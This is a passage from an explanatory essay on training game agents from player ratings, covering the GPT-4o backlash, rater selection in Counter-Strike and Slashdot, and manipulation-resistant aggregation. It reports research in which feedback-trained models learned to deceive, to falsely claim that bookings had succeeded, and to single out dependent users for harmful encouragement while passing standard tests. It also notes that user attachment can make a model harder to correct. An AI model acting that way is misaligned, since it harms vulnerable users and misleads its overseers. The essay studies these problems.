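| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider benefits to society | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11.4% |

A developer who wanted to learn from this campaign would first have to work out how many people it represented. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. But OpenAI's figure of 0.1% is also flawed. Campaigners pointed out that ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. A count of users also doesn't measure how much each person lost.

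The developer would then have to separate complaints about the new model from grief for the old one. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English reactions, includes a user who cried all morning over a lost bond and another who found that the new model struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Both might have given GPT-5 a thumbs down, but only the second described a fault that engineers could look for. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the common claim that GPT-4o's successors were colder and concluded that their empathy had not changed, so users can notice a real change and still be wrong about what it is.

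Some of the anger was about the decision itself. Lai examined 1,482 posts from 381 accounts in the first days of the campaign and found that complaints about lost choice were associated with protests framed in terms of rights. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a developer who announces a change early and lets people keep the old version for a while might get ratings that better reflect the new one. Keeping the old version available is harder in a persistent world, where all players meet the same characters.

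OpenAI says that users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose how warm and enthusiastic the model should be. But the company and the campaigners wanted opposite things on emotional reliance. Wu notes that OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Training GPT-5 on the ratings of the most attached users could have undone that improvement. A developer who makes a change to protect users therefore shouldn't let approval ratings alone decide whether it stays.

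### A model that learned whom to manipulate

A chatbot that talks to people one at a time can also treat its most dependent users differently from the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on feedback can cause this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models, which gave a thumbs up or down. Training then made the approved answers more likely.

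The researchers tried four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful wish, such as using drugs again, and approved of answers that encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed, and users reacted badly when it reported the failure. The other two involved advice about risky decisions and questions about politics. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, hiding the risks of bad decisions and agreeing with extreme political views.

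At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users, most of whom rewarded good advice while a minority still rewarded harmful encouragement. The background text described this minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It also learned to do this when the background text didn't describe them as gullible.

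An invented example shows why so few people can have this effect. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of dependent ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% and 90% respectively. With 98 ordinary users and two dependent ones, the expected numbers are as follows:

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs up from 100 users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 78.8 |
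| Encourages everyone | 11.6 |
| Encourages only the two dependent users | 80.2 |

The gain from targeting is small, but nothing else in the reward signal opposes it.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but this had little effect even when the examples made up to 75% of it. They also had another language model remove conversations it classified as harmful. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

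Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2% of users rewarded manipulation, the model scored no differently than before training, presumably because the tests included no users like those it had learned to target. Adding the safe examples improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour.

The experiment used simulated users designed to reward harm, so it can't show how many real people would. Its models were small, though the same thing happened with larger ones of up to 27 billion parameters. A companion in a persistent world could remember which players confide in it every night, which would give it plenty of information for targeting. Paid annotators are safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

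### Companions chosen for engagement

Williams and colleagues' users were simulated, but Chai Research had already tried a milder form of this training on real users of its app, which lets people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai tried to make people talk for longer and come back more often. The company kept the chatbot itself the same, but had it write four possible replies to each message and used a reward model to choose which one to send.

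The reward models learned mainly from implicit feedback. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and a third whether both would happen. The company tested each on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users who still came back on day 30 |
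|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so an increase of 30% could mean that 13 users in 100 came back instead of 10. The methods also ranked differently on the two measures of engagement, as predicting whether people would continue gave the longest conversations but the smallest gain in users who returned.

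Star ratings were less useful. Users gave 84.3% of the replies they rated the maximum of four stars and only 1.6% the minimum of one. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which could be chance, while one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Wren's fans would produce a similar pattern, because when nearly every rating is the maximum, only the low ones carry much information. But users may have rated highly out of politeness rather than attachment, or the unhappy ones may have left without rating anything.

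This 2023 result, with a chatbot far weaker than current ones, shows that a company can use players' behaviour to select replies that bring people back. As with PUBG's unlabelled AI opponents, however, the time people spent doesn't show whether they would have approved of the method or whether they were better off.

### How attachment can feed on itself

In a world where the agent keeps learning, these effects could reinforce one another:

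1. Some of the agent's habits, such as remembering a player's troubles or always taking the player's side, make people fond of it.
2. Fond players rate it higher, whatever it does that evening.
3. Training credits the higher ratings to the agent's recent behaviour, including those habits, and makes them more common.
4. More players become fond of it, while those who dislike the habits leave and stop rating.

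The last step can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. If 20 of 100 raters are fans and half the others leave, the fans' share rises from 20% to 33%.

How strongly training favours attachment depends on how many future ratings the algorithm counts. Suppose Wren can spend each evening either giving useful advice, which adds 0.3 stars to that evening's rating, or being affectionate, which adds 0.1 stars to that evening's rating and to every later one. Over three evenings, advice adds 0.9 stars in total and affection 0.6. Over five, both add 1.5, and over ten, advice adds 3.0 and affection 5.5. An algorithm that counts only the next rating would teach Wren to give advice, and one that counts a fortnight of ratings would teach it to be affectionate. A developer who switches to long-term satisfaction to avoid flattery could therefore reward attachment instead.

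The evidence is stronger for separate parts of this loop than for the whole. OpenAI's update shows that users' approval can contribute to flattery, and Chai's experiment shows that a company can select for replies that bring people back. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding their model over as many as ten steps of a conversation. This produced no more harm than rewarding it over one or two steps because the training was too unstable, but with better algorithms it might.

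Attachment may also make an agent harder to correct. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its removal. The model doesn't need to intend this. If players threaten to leave whenever a developer changes a companion they love, the developer has a reason not to fix the companion's faults.

### When attachment is a benefit

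Fondness can also be a sensible response to good treatment. If a companion has kept a player company through a lonely winter, the player's high ratings reflect a real benefit, and a developer who subtracted all affection from the ratings would miss that benefit.

Some users do report benefits. Wu cites interviews with 18 Replika users who said their relationships could be rewarding and improve their sense of well-being, though we can't tell from 18 willing interviewees how common these benefits are. 量子位 mentions autistic users who relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words. It also describes lawsuits, including seven filed together in November 2025, which allege that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions during long conversations, but these allegations don't prove harm.

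A developer could get better evidence from the game's own records by checking whether fans give lower ratings on evenings when the log shows the companion made a serious mistake, such as leading the party into a trap. If they do, their attachment hasn't replaced their judgement. Blind comparisons would also help, although devoted fans may recognise the old version's style. If fans prefer its replies without knowing which version wrote them, they are attached to something in its behaviour and not just its name.

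Neither test shows whether the attachment is good for the player. A developer can't assign attachment at random, but it could give a randomly chosen group a warmer version of the companion, which may make them more attached. Months later, it could ask players about things the ratings don't cover, such as whether they still see their friends and whether they regret the time they spent.

Building on Williams and colleagues' experiment, a developer could also give the agent the same request from its most devoted players and from people who hardly know it, then have someone outside the game judge the answers. If the devoted players get worse advice, their high ratings are not evidence that the agent is treating them well.

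## Selecting raters and weighting them by track record

Developers who can't trust the players who volunteer ratings can choose the raters themselves. They can also assign cases instead of letting players pick what to rate, and hide whom or what a player is judging. Another option is track-record weighting, which gives more weight to ratings from players whose earlier ratings proved more accurate.

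The most direct evidence comes from Counter-Strike, Valve's team shooter, where players judged cheating cases and Valve trained a model on their verdicts. That model is used for moderation, not to play a character such as a companion or shopkeeper, and Counter-Strike is played in separate matches rather than in a persistent world. The rest of the evidence comes from a discussion site and mathematics, and applies to persistent worlds by analogy.

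### Why assigning cases weakens an organised group

Suppose a game world has 2,000 ordinary players, of whom 60% prefer shopkeeper A and 40% prefer shopkeeper B, and a mining guild of 60 who all prefer B. If rating is voluntary, a tenth of the ordinary players might vote, along with the entire guild. B then wins by 140 votes to 120. If the developers instead draw 200 players at random and all of them answer, about six will be guild members, and A wins by about 117 to 83.

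The benefit disappears if most of the players drawn don't answer. If all six guild members accept the invitation but only a tenth of the other 194 do, B wins again, by about 14 votes to 12. A small reward for answering could raise the response rate, but with the same risks as the Tribunal's payments.

Random assignment also makes it hard for a guild to go after a particular target. If each case goes to nine random jurors from this population, the chance that guild members will fill five of the nine places is less than one in 400,000.

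Hiding identities helps when a juror happens to get a friend's or a rival's case. Riot's Tribunal removed players' names, but agents are harder to disguise. Researchers could identify the anonymous chatbots on Chatbot Arena from their answers, and in a persistent world everyone may recognise the only blacksmith in a village. Developers could change the names and places in a transcript, but they can't remove everything that identifies a character without also removing context that jurors need. For example, a guard's suspicion of a visitor may look unreasonable to a juror who doesn't know that the visitor robbed the town last year.

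### How Counter-Strike's jury worked

Valve introduced its jury, Overwatch, in 2013. It is unrelated to Blizzard's game of the same name. According to Valve's explanation, quoted in GameWatcher (2013), the company selected jurors, whom it called investigators, based on their competitive wins, account age, hours played, skill group and how few reports other players had made against them. Investigators who had served before also had an accuracy score, and active, accurate ones received more cases.

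According to Quarter to Three's *CS:GO getting community moderation with Overwatch Investigators*, a case opened after enough players had complained about someone or after complaints suddenly spiked. Each investigator could then choose to watch a randomly selected segment of eight rounds, which took about ten minutes. The replay showed players' outlines, according to the Counter-Strike wiki on Fandom. The outlines help investigators spot a wallhack, a cheat that reveals opponents behind walls, by letting them check whether the suspect's aim follows someone who should be out of sight.

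Rock Paper Shotgun explains that investigators chose between "insufficient evidence" and guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt" for each charge. The case closed when their verdicts overwhelmingly agreed. PC Gamer's *CS:GO community to regulate itself through "Overwatch"* reports that Valve ran a trial phase before it enforced any bans. A trial like this lets a company learn which investigators are reliable before their verdicts can get players banned.

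Verdicts from accurate investigators carried more weight. According to Candid.Technology, an investigator's score rose when they voted with the majority and fell when they didn't, and accurate investigators also earned experience points in the game.

Statisticians have a standard formula for such weights. If jurors make independent mistakes, and are equally likely to be wrong about the guilty and the innocent, the most accurate way to combine their votes gives a juror who is right with probability p this weight:

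weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A juror who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% juror outvotes five 60% jurors. A juror who guesses gets zero. The weights are only as accurate as the estimate of p, the juror's probability of being right, and agreement with the majority can be a poor estimate, as in the Tribunal.

### A model that predicts the jury

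In 2016, Valve programmer John McDonald noticed that the Counter-Strike community seemed to talk only about cheating. Valve spent about a year building VACnet, a deep learning system that McDonald described at a 2018 conference. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* reports how the system worked.

Valve began with aimbots, programs that aim for the player, because their use shows at a specific moment, when the player shoots. For each shot, the system recorded the weapon, the distance, whether the shot hit, and how the player's view moved vertically and horizontally from half a second before the shot to a quarter of a second after it.

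One lucky shot is weak evidence of cheating, so VACnet analyzed a sequence of 140 shots from an eight-round window to estimate how likely a human juror would be to convict. It sent suspicious cases to Overwatch, where investigators decided them, and Valve used the verdicts to train VACnet further.

Valve bought enough processors for VACnet to examine every player in about 600,000 matches a day, whether or not anyone had reported them. Players could still report one another, and McDonald considered this important because whenever jurors learned to recognise a new kind of cheating, the model could learn it from them. According to the abstract of the talk by McDonald (2018), regular retraining allowed VACnet to pick up new cheating behaviour within hours, and certain types of cheat had become a hundred times rarer.

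### What a conviction rate measures

Investigators convicted the suspect in 15 to 30% of the cases that players sent, compared with 80 to 95% of VACnet's cases. When Valve quietly extended VACnet to a two-on-two mode, the conviction rate was 99% until cheaters adapted.

These rates show how often investigators agreed with whoever sent the case, not how many cheaters Valve caught. Suppose a game has 1,000 cheaters and every conviction is correct. A cautious model that sends 100 cases and gets 90 convictions leaves 910 cheaters still playing. A less cautious model might send 1,500 cases and get 750 convictions. Its conviction rate is only 50%, but it catches more than eight times as many cheaters.

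A high rate also doesn't prove that the convictions are correct, because VACnet learned to predict what investigators would decide. If investigators often mistook great skill for cheating, VACnet would learn to send them very skilled players, they would convict those players, and the rate would stay high. Esports Edition's *What should Overwatch investigators look for when they're reviewing a case?* warns investigators that a suspect may be much more experienced than they are and play in a way they don't recognise.

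Investigators did not confirm 70 to 85% of players' reports. Some of these were false reports from sore losers, but others probably concerned real cheaters who hid their cheating well or did nothing suspicious in the eight rounds that investigators saw.

Developers could estimate how many cheaters both methods miss by also showing jurors a random sample of players whom nobody has reported and the model classifies as innocent. Jurors would spend this time mostly on innocent players, but without the sample the model would rarely get training examples of the cheating it misses.

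### Testing jurors on cases with known answers

As in the Tribunal, investigators could have scored well without looking at the evidence, by always voting "insufficient evidence" on players' cases and always convicting on VACnet's. Mixing the two kinds of case makes voting the same way every time less effective. If half the cases come from players, with a 20% conviction rate, and half from VACnet, with a 90% rate, then 55% of all cases end in conviction. Always convicting would match the verdict 55% of the time, and never convicting would match it 45% of the time.

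A stronger check is to take test cases that the developers already know the answers to and mix them with real cases so that jurors can't tell which is which. Companies that hire annotators do this routinely, whereas Overwatch's published scoring compared investigators with one another.

Ten test cases are enough to catch most careless jurors. Suppose half of the ten suspects are guilty, and the pass mark is eight correct answers. Someone who always gives the same verdict gets five right and fails. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing, and a juror who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance.

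Suitable cases are hard to find. A company could take innocent players from supervised tournaments and guilty ones from accounts where its software had directly detected a cheat program. But the players it has already caught may be the clumsiest cheaters, so jurors who pass might still miss subtle ones. Jurors may also share the answers online, so the company needs a steady supply of new cases.

An agent's developers could build similar tests from the game's records, for example by asking whether a healer ignored a wounded teammate it could have helped.

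### How reasonable doubt distorts the labels

Valve told investigators to presume that the suspect was innocent. That makes sense when a guilty verdict leads to a ban, because a wrongly banned player suffers more than an investigator who meets the same cheater again. But it makes the verdicts misleading as labels for training a model.

Suppose every juror who watches a replay thinks there is an 80% chance that the suspect is cheating, but each needs to be 95% sure to convict. They all vote "insufficient evidence". A model trained on their votes learns to predict a near-zero chance of conviction, even though every juror thought the suspect was probably cheating.

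Subtle cheaters accumulate among the suspects whose cases jurors mark "insufficient evidence." Suppose 400 of 1,000 suspects are cheating, and jurors convict 200 of them along with six innocent players. About a quarter of the 794 suspects they don't convict are cheaters. If the developers use all 794 as examples of honest play, the model learns to classify subtle cheating as honest play.

Developers can avoid this by asking jurors how likely they think it is that the suspect cheated, training the model on those estimates, and applying the strict standard only when deciding whom to punish. The same applies to other agents. If developers ask players to mark a guard's behaviour as unacceptable only when the players are certain, developers shouldn't treat unmarked behaviour as good.

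### From jurors to labellers in Counter-Strike 2

Valve disabled Overwatch around the time it announced Counter-Strike 2 and restored it in an update on 25 April 2024, according to GGRecon's *What does Overwatch mean in CS2?*. Dust2.in's *VacNet 3.0 rolled out for initial testing* reports that Valve also began initial tests of a new version of the model. In late May 2026, ban notices began to name VACnet instead of VAC, Valve's older anti-cheat software, according to ExitLag's *CS2 VACnet Update* (2026).

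*Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* (Понікарчик, 2026) reports that Valve gave a limited number of players access to a new version of Overwatch in August 2026. The players' verdicts serve as training data for VACnet and don't directly affect the suspect. PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026) calls the new version the VACNet Labeling System. The invited testers watch scenes flagged by the system as suspicious, rather than long replays, and answer four questions about help with aiming, wallhacks, scripts that automate jumping, and behaviour that suggests a bot.

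Separating the labels from the punishment removes the main reason for demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt, so Valve could now ask jurors for their best guesses. It also weakens some stakes, since a juror can no longer get a rival banned directly, though they can still influence what VACnet learns. If VACnet also selects the scenes and people see only suspicious ones, testers can correct its false alarms but will seldom see the cheating it misses.

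The latest reports suggest that Valve has had more success with obvious cheats than with subtle ones. rdy.gg (2026) covered a patch of 29 July 2026 that closed an exploit and made detection much better. It quotes a cheat seller who feared that the patch might end "ragehacking", or cheating without trying to hide it, in the game's main ranked mode, but said that the least intrusive products still worked. According to the headline of GRYOnline.pl's *W co trzecim meczu był „jawny oszust”, teraz zniknęli niemal całkowicie*, blatant cheaters have almost vanished after appearing in one match in three. A model trained on strict verdicts should produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that Valve's model was trained that way, because subtle cheating is harder to detect however a model is trained.

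### Rating the raters on Slashdot

Slashdot, a technology news site, asked its users to check one another's votes. Lampe and Resnick's *Slash(dot) and Burn* (2004) examines two months of the site's records from summer 2003, which include 489,948 comments and 293,608 votes on them.

Slashdot rationed votes on comments by giving five points at a time to users with high "karma", a reputation they earned partly by writing comments that others rated highly. These moderators had three days to use the points. Each point raised or lowered a comment's score by one, on a scale from −1 to +5, and came with a reason such as "Insightful" or "Troll". Unlike investigators in Overwatch, moderators chose which comments to judge.

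The site did assign cases in a second stage, called meta-moderation. It showed other users a set of past votes, each with the comment and the moderator's reason, and asked whether each vote was fair. Moderators whose votes were often unfair could lose their eligibility, and good ones received more points. Users made 1,576,937 of these judgements, more than five for every vote.

Rationing votes prevented any one moderator from dominating. Apart from paid staff, the most active of the 24,069 moderators cast 164 votes, or about 0.06% of the total. In LambdaMOO, by contrast, residents could rate Cobot as often as they liked, and one of them did a large part of its training.

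Meta-moderators agreed with 92% of the votes they reviewed, including 94% of the positive votes but only 77% of the negative ones, so the community agreed more on what to praise than on what to punish. Only 453 moderators, about 2%, had most of their votes judged unfair.

When meta-moderators found a vote unfair, the comment's score was corrected only if another moderator voted the other way. Among votes that at least two thirds of the meta-moderators rejected, 34% of the positive ones and 40% of the negative ones were reversed. Some good comments therefore kept low scores. Moderators could also hide low-scoring comments from their own view, and only 9% of comments that started at −1 received any vote, compared with 30% of those that started at +2.

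Game developers keep the data, so if they discover in June that a rater has been unreliable since March, they can remove that rater's ratings and retrain the agent. Retraining doesn't undo what the agent did to players in the meantime.

### Limiting influence to what a rater has earned

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the influence limiter, a method that weights raters by their track record and puts a mathematical limit on the damage from manipulation. It is designed for a system that predicts how a person or group, called the target, will rate an item.

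Each rating moves the system's prediction. If the target later rates the same item, the system can check whether the move brought the prediction closer to or further from that rating. The limiter keeps a running total of the good each rater has done minus the harm. It restricts the rater's next move so that the move can do no more harm than this total plus a small starting allowance.

To limit the total damage from an attacker with n accounts to c, a developer can give each account an allowance of c/n. This guarantee doesn't depend on how many other raters are honest, whereas the SafetyMix filters work only if most labels are true.

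A simplified, invented example shows how the weights change. A system predicts whether a panel of players will approve of things that a companion agent did, where 1 means approval and 0 means disapproval. It starts at 0.5 each time. A rater then gives a 0 or a 1, and the system moves the prediction towards it:

new prediction = (1 − w) × 0.5 + w × rating

A correct rating from a rater with weight w reduces the error by w/2, and a wrong one increases it by w/2. The system adds the improvement to the rater's weight or subtracts the harm, so a correct rating multiplies the weight by 1.5 and a wrong one halves it. The developer will accept total damage of 1 from an attacker with ten accounts, so everyone starts with a weight of 0.1.

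Ines is honest but makes one early mistake. Otto is an attacker who rates honestly four times and then lies.

| Case | Ines | Her weight afterwards | Otto | His weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.150 | Right | 0.150 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.075 | Right | 0.225 |
| 3 | Right | 0.113 | Right | 0.338 |
| 4 | Right | 0.169 | Right | 0.506 |
| 5 | Right | 0.253 | Lies | 0.253 |

They finish with the same weight, because the system can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. But Otto waited until his rating counted for more, so his lie moved the prediction 0.25 in the wrong direction, while Ines's mistake moved it only 0.075. If Otto keeps lying, his weight halves each time, and all his lies together can do at most 0.506 of harm. His four honest ratings did 0.406 of good, so the net damage can't exceed his allowance of 0.1.

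Honest newcomers have little influence at first. Starting from 0.1, Ines would need six correct ratings in a row to reach full weight. If the developer wanted the same protection against an attacker with 1,000 accounts, everyone would start at 0.001, and Ines would need 18. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c, and that any equally robust system must lose about this much in the worst case. It takes many ratings to distinguish someone who knows the answer from someone who guesses. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a robust system has to give every rater zero weight.

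The limiter measures only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker may be able to submit ratings that look harmless now but cause the system to misinterpret later ones. Resnick and Sami left this problem open. The system also gets no feedback when the target never rates the item, so a player with a high weight could safely lie about an obscure quest.

### What it costs to become a rater

The limiter works best when accounts are hard to obtain, because it needs a bound on their number. Games can require time, money or some proof of identity. Overwatch used account age and hours played, and the Tribunal used a minimum level. Blizzard's shooter of the same name as Overwatch requires an account with a linked mobile phone number to play, according to its PlayStation store page.

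Requiring 100 hours of play is no burden to enthusiasts, who would have played anyway. Someone who wants 60 Sybil accounts needs 6,000 hours, unless they buy old accounts or have a program play for them. Phone numbers cost money, but the cost per vote falls as each account casts more votes. If a number costs $10 and the account casts 500 votes before anyone notices, each vote costs two cents. Entry requirements therefore deter attackers most when the company also detects and bans false accounts, because the attacker has to meet the requirements again for each replacement.

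These requirements also exclude honest people. A phone rule can shut out children without a phone and people who share one. A minimum level shuts out beginners, who may be the people an agent treats worst. In the vote on the town guard, 73 of 100 players preferred a warning. Suppose 40 of those 73, and none of the other 27, were newcomers. If only experienced players can vote, the result is 33 to 27, and a gang that robs newcomers needs seven extra votes to reverse it instead of 47.

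Requiring a clean record creates another weakness. Overwatch preferred investigators with few reports against them, so a guild could have tried to disqualify someone by reporting them repeatedly. A company's mistake can also spoil a player's record. In January 2026, Valve reversed VAC bans it had wrongly given to a small number of Counter-Strike 2 players, according to PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026).

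A company could instead combine many signals into one score. According to Edgegap's *Anti Cheat Deep Dive*, Valve matches players with one another using a Trust Score that predicts how likely each player is to be banned. A similar score could help select raters. It would be harder to fake than a phone number, but players might never learn why they had lost their vote.

One compromise is to let everyone rate but set entry requirements only for roles with extra power, such as deciding bans. Developers would still see newcomers' ratings and could compare them with those of established players and investigate any large difference.

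### An attacker who builds a good record first

Weighting raters by track record gives a patient attacker a reason to build a good record and misuse the influence later. In Overwatch, an investigator who judged honestly for months would have received more cases and had more influence on each. Random assignment would still have made it hard to use that influence to protect a particular friend.

A cheat seller wants VACnet to treat everyone who uses the product as innocent, not just a particular friend. An investigator working for the seller could judge all other cases honestly, keep an excellent score, and vote "insufficient evidence" whenever the seller's product appeared.

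Requiring overwhelming agreement makes it easier for jurors who work for a cheat's seller to block convictions. Suppose a conviction needs eight votes out of nine, and a tenth of all jurors work for the seller. About 23% of juries will include at least two of them, which is enough to block a conviction even if every honest juror votes guilty. If the developers then use these cases as examples of honest play, the model learns to ignore the cheat.

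Keeping a separate score for each type of case would help, because an excellent record on wallhacks would no longer add weight to a verdict on aimbots. But each score would be based on fewer cases. Including the newest cheats in test cases would also expose the seller's jurors, provided Valve had already identified those cheats by other means.

Slashdot's rationing limited such an attacker to a few points at a time, whatever their karma. The influence limiter makes the attacker do nearly as much good as harm, but it measures both by prediction error. In a game, Otto could build up his weight as a rater by correctly rating how a companion carries luggage, then use it to distort the ratings of how the companion treats newcomers. Developers who care more about the treatment of newcomers should count errors about it more heavily.

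### Questions without a right answer

All these methods need something to compare a rating with. Whether a player cheated is a matter of fact, even when jurors can't be sure of it. When Valve brought Overwatch to its battle game Dota 2, the system covered only cheating and griefing. Dot Esports noted that toxicity and smurfing, in which an experienced player uses a second account to face weaker opponents, are more subjective.

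When players judge something like humour, weighting them by track record can exclude a legitimate minority's views, just as filtering by user can. Suppose 60% of players want a companion to joke more and 40% want it to joke less, and developers score everyone by agreement with the majority. After ten questions about jokes, the majority has a perfect record and the minority a record of zero. In a weighted vote, nearly everyone would then appear to want more jokes. Developers should therefore weight answers about facts by accuracy, such as whether a healer reached a wounded player in time, and count people equally on matters of taste.

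The influence limiter partly avoids the problem when it makes recommendations for one person, because that person's later rating is the right answer for them. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* extends this idea with a protocol for deciding whom to interact with. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. A personal companion could use something similar. But a town guard has to treat everyone who passes the same way, so somebody must decide whose later judgement counts as correct, and accuracy records can't settle that.

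### Jurors from a partisan population

A random jury represents the people it is drawn from, including their prejudices. Suppose 70% of a world's players belong to the Red faction and always side with it, and the rest always vote the other way. Red will have a majority on about 90% of random nine-player juries, so it will win a larger share of cases than its share of the players.

Hiding names does little if the dispute is about whether a guard was too harsh on Red raiders, since everyone can see which side the case concerns. Test cases may not help either, because Red jurors could answer honestly when a case doesn't involve their faction and favor Red when it does. If the developers score jurors by agreement with the majority, fair-minded jurors will lose influence whenever they vote against a Red majority.

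Slashdot's second stage has the same limitation, because its meta-moderators came from the same community as its moderators. Their 92% agreement shows that users shared a standard, but a prejudice most of them held would also have produced agreement. The influence limiter would reward raters for accurately predicting the target's opinion, so if the target group were mostly Red players, it would reward the raters who best predicted Red's opinion.

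Like courts, game companies can exclude people from judging cases in which they have an obvious interest, using company records to identify them. This works well for a dispute within one guild, when thousands of outsiders can judge it. It fails when a dispute divides the whole game world, because excluding every player on the Red side, for example, leaves the verdict to Red's rivals.

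## Combining ratings so that numbers and false reports count for less

When a dispute divides a whole game world, developers may find no neutral jurors, but they can change how they combine everyone's ratings. The rule they choose determines how much a guild gains by recruiting voters and how much a player gains by lying. The evidence on these rules comes from proofs, simulations and a fact-checking system on the social network X, so it applies to agents in persistent worlds only by analogy.

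### What a median can withstand

Suppose nine players each give a companion four stars, and four guild members then agree to give it one star. The mean falls from 4 to 3.1, but the median, the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted, stays at 4. If ten guild members do this instead, they outnumber the other players and the median drops to 1, while the mean drops only to 2.4. A coordinated group therefore has little influence on the median while it is a minority of the raters, but can set the median once it is a majority.

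The median protects less well when honest players disagree. Suppose the nine honest ratings are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Four one-star ratings now lower the median from 4 to 3, and the mean also falls to 3. The median also treats an honest minority the same way as a guild. If a guard treats 60 players well and robs 40 newcomers, 60 ratings of four stars and 40 of one star still have a median of 4. When players choose between only two options, the median is the same as a majority vote, so it would not have stopped the mining guild.

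On a graded scale, though, a median removes a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three players want a companion to make 2, 4 and 9 jokes an hour. If the developer uses the mean, the companion makes 5, and the third player can raise that to 9 by claiming to want 21. If the developer uses the median, the companion makes 4 jokes whether that player says 9 or 21. The first player can't gain by exaggerating either, since only a claim above 4 would move the median, and that would raise it further above 2.

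This works if preferences are single-peaked, which means each player has one favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose instead that the third player likes 9 jokes best but would rather have 2 than 4, because occasional jokes break the mood. That player can benefit from lying, since claiming to want none lowers the median from 4 to 2.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980) which rules are strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked and voters report only their favourite settings. Every such rule that treats voters alike takes the median of their votes and some fixed votes that the designer adds. A developer could use fixed votes to make an agent harder to change. If nine players want 4 jokes an hour, a guild needs ten votes to bring the number to zero. Adding five fixed votes at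 4 raises the requirement to 15, but an honest group that wants the same change also needs 15. The theorem covers only false reports, so someone with enough Sybil accounts can still control the median.

### How one labeller can mislead RLHF

Agents have many qualities, and developers infer what people want from comparisons instead of asking for a number. Kleine Buening and colleagues extended strategyproofness to this setting. They call an RLHF method strategyproof if no labeller can expect to get an agent they like better by answering according to false preferences, whatever the other labellers do.

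One existing method fits a separate reward to each labeller and chooses the behaviour with the highest total reward. In the original example, retold with shopkeepers in the table, one labeller cares only about speed and the other only about politeness. Shopkeeper A scores 0.5 on both, while Shopkeeper B scores 0.75 on speed and zero on politeness.

| | Reward for the first labeller | Reward for the second labeller | Total |
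|---|---|---|---|
| A, if both are honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B, if both are honest | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A, if the first pretends to dislike politeness | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, if the first pretends to dislike politeness | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The lie makes B win and raises the first labeller's true reward from 0.50 to 0.75. A similar lie works against a method that maximises the worst-off labeller's reward.

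The damage can be much greater. Suppose ten players each gain 1 point from a healer who comes promptly, and an eleventh gains 0.01 from a slow healer who wears a red hat. Nobody cares about hats. If the eleventh player chooses red hats so consistently that the fitted reward for a red hat is 10.1, the slow healer wins by 10.1 to 10, and the true total falls from 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that one labeller can do almost unlimited harm in this way. In this worst case, each honest player has a mild preference and the liar can feign one as strong as all of theirs combined.

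Full protection against false reports can also greatly reduce the total value to labellers. With k labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total. The proof turns the method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one voter or choose between only two options. Suppose ten labellers all value one behaviour at nearly 1, but the method follows one of them, who slightly prefers another behaviour that is worthless to the other nine. The total is then 1 instead of nearly 10.

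### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this cost by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward to each labeller's comparisons, as a list of weights on features such as speed and politeness.
2. Work out the range of weights that are consistent with each labeller's answers.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
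4. Score each possible way of behaving by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the one with the highest score.

The most that labeller i can expect to gain by lying is then:

constant × κ_i × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

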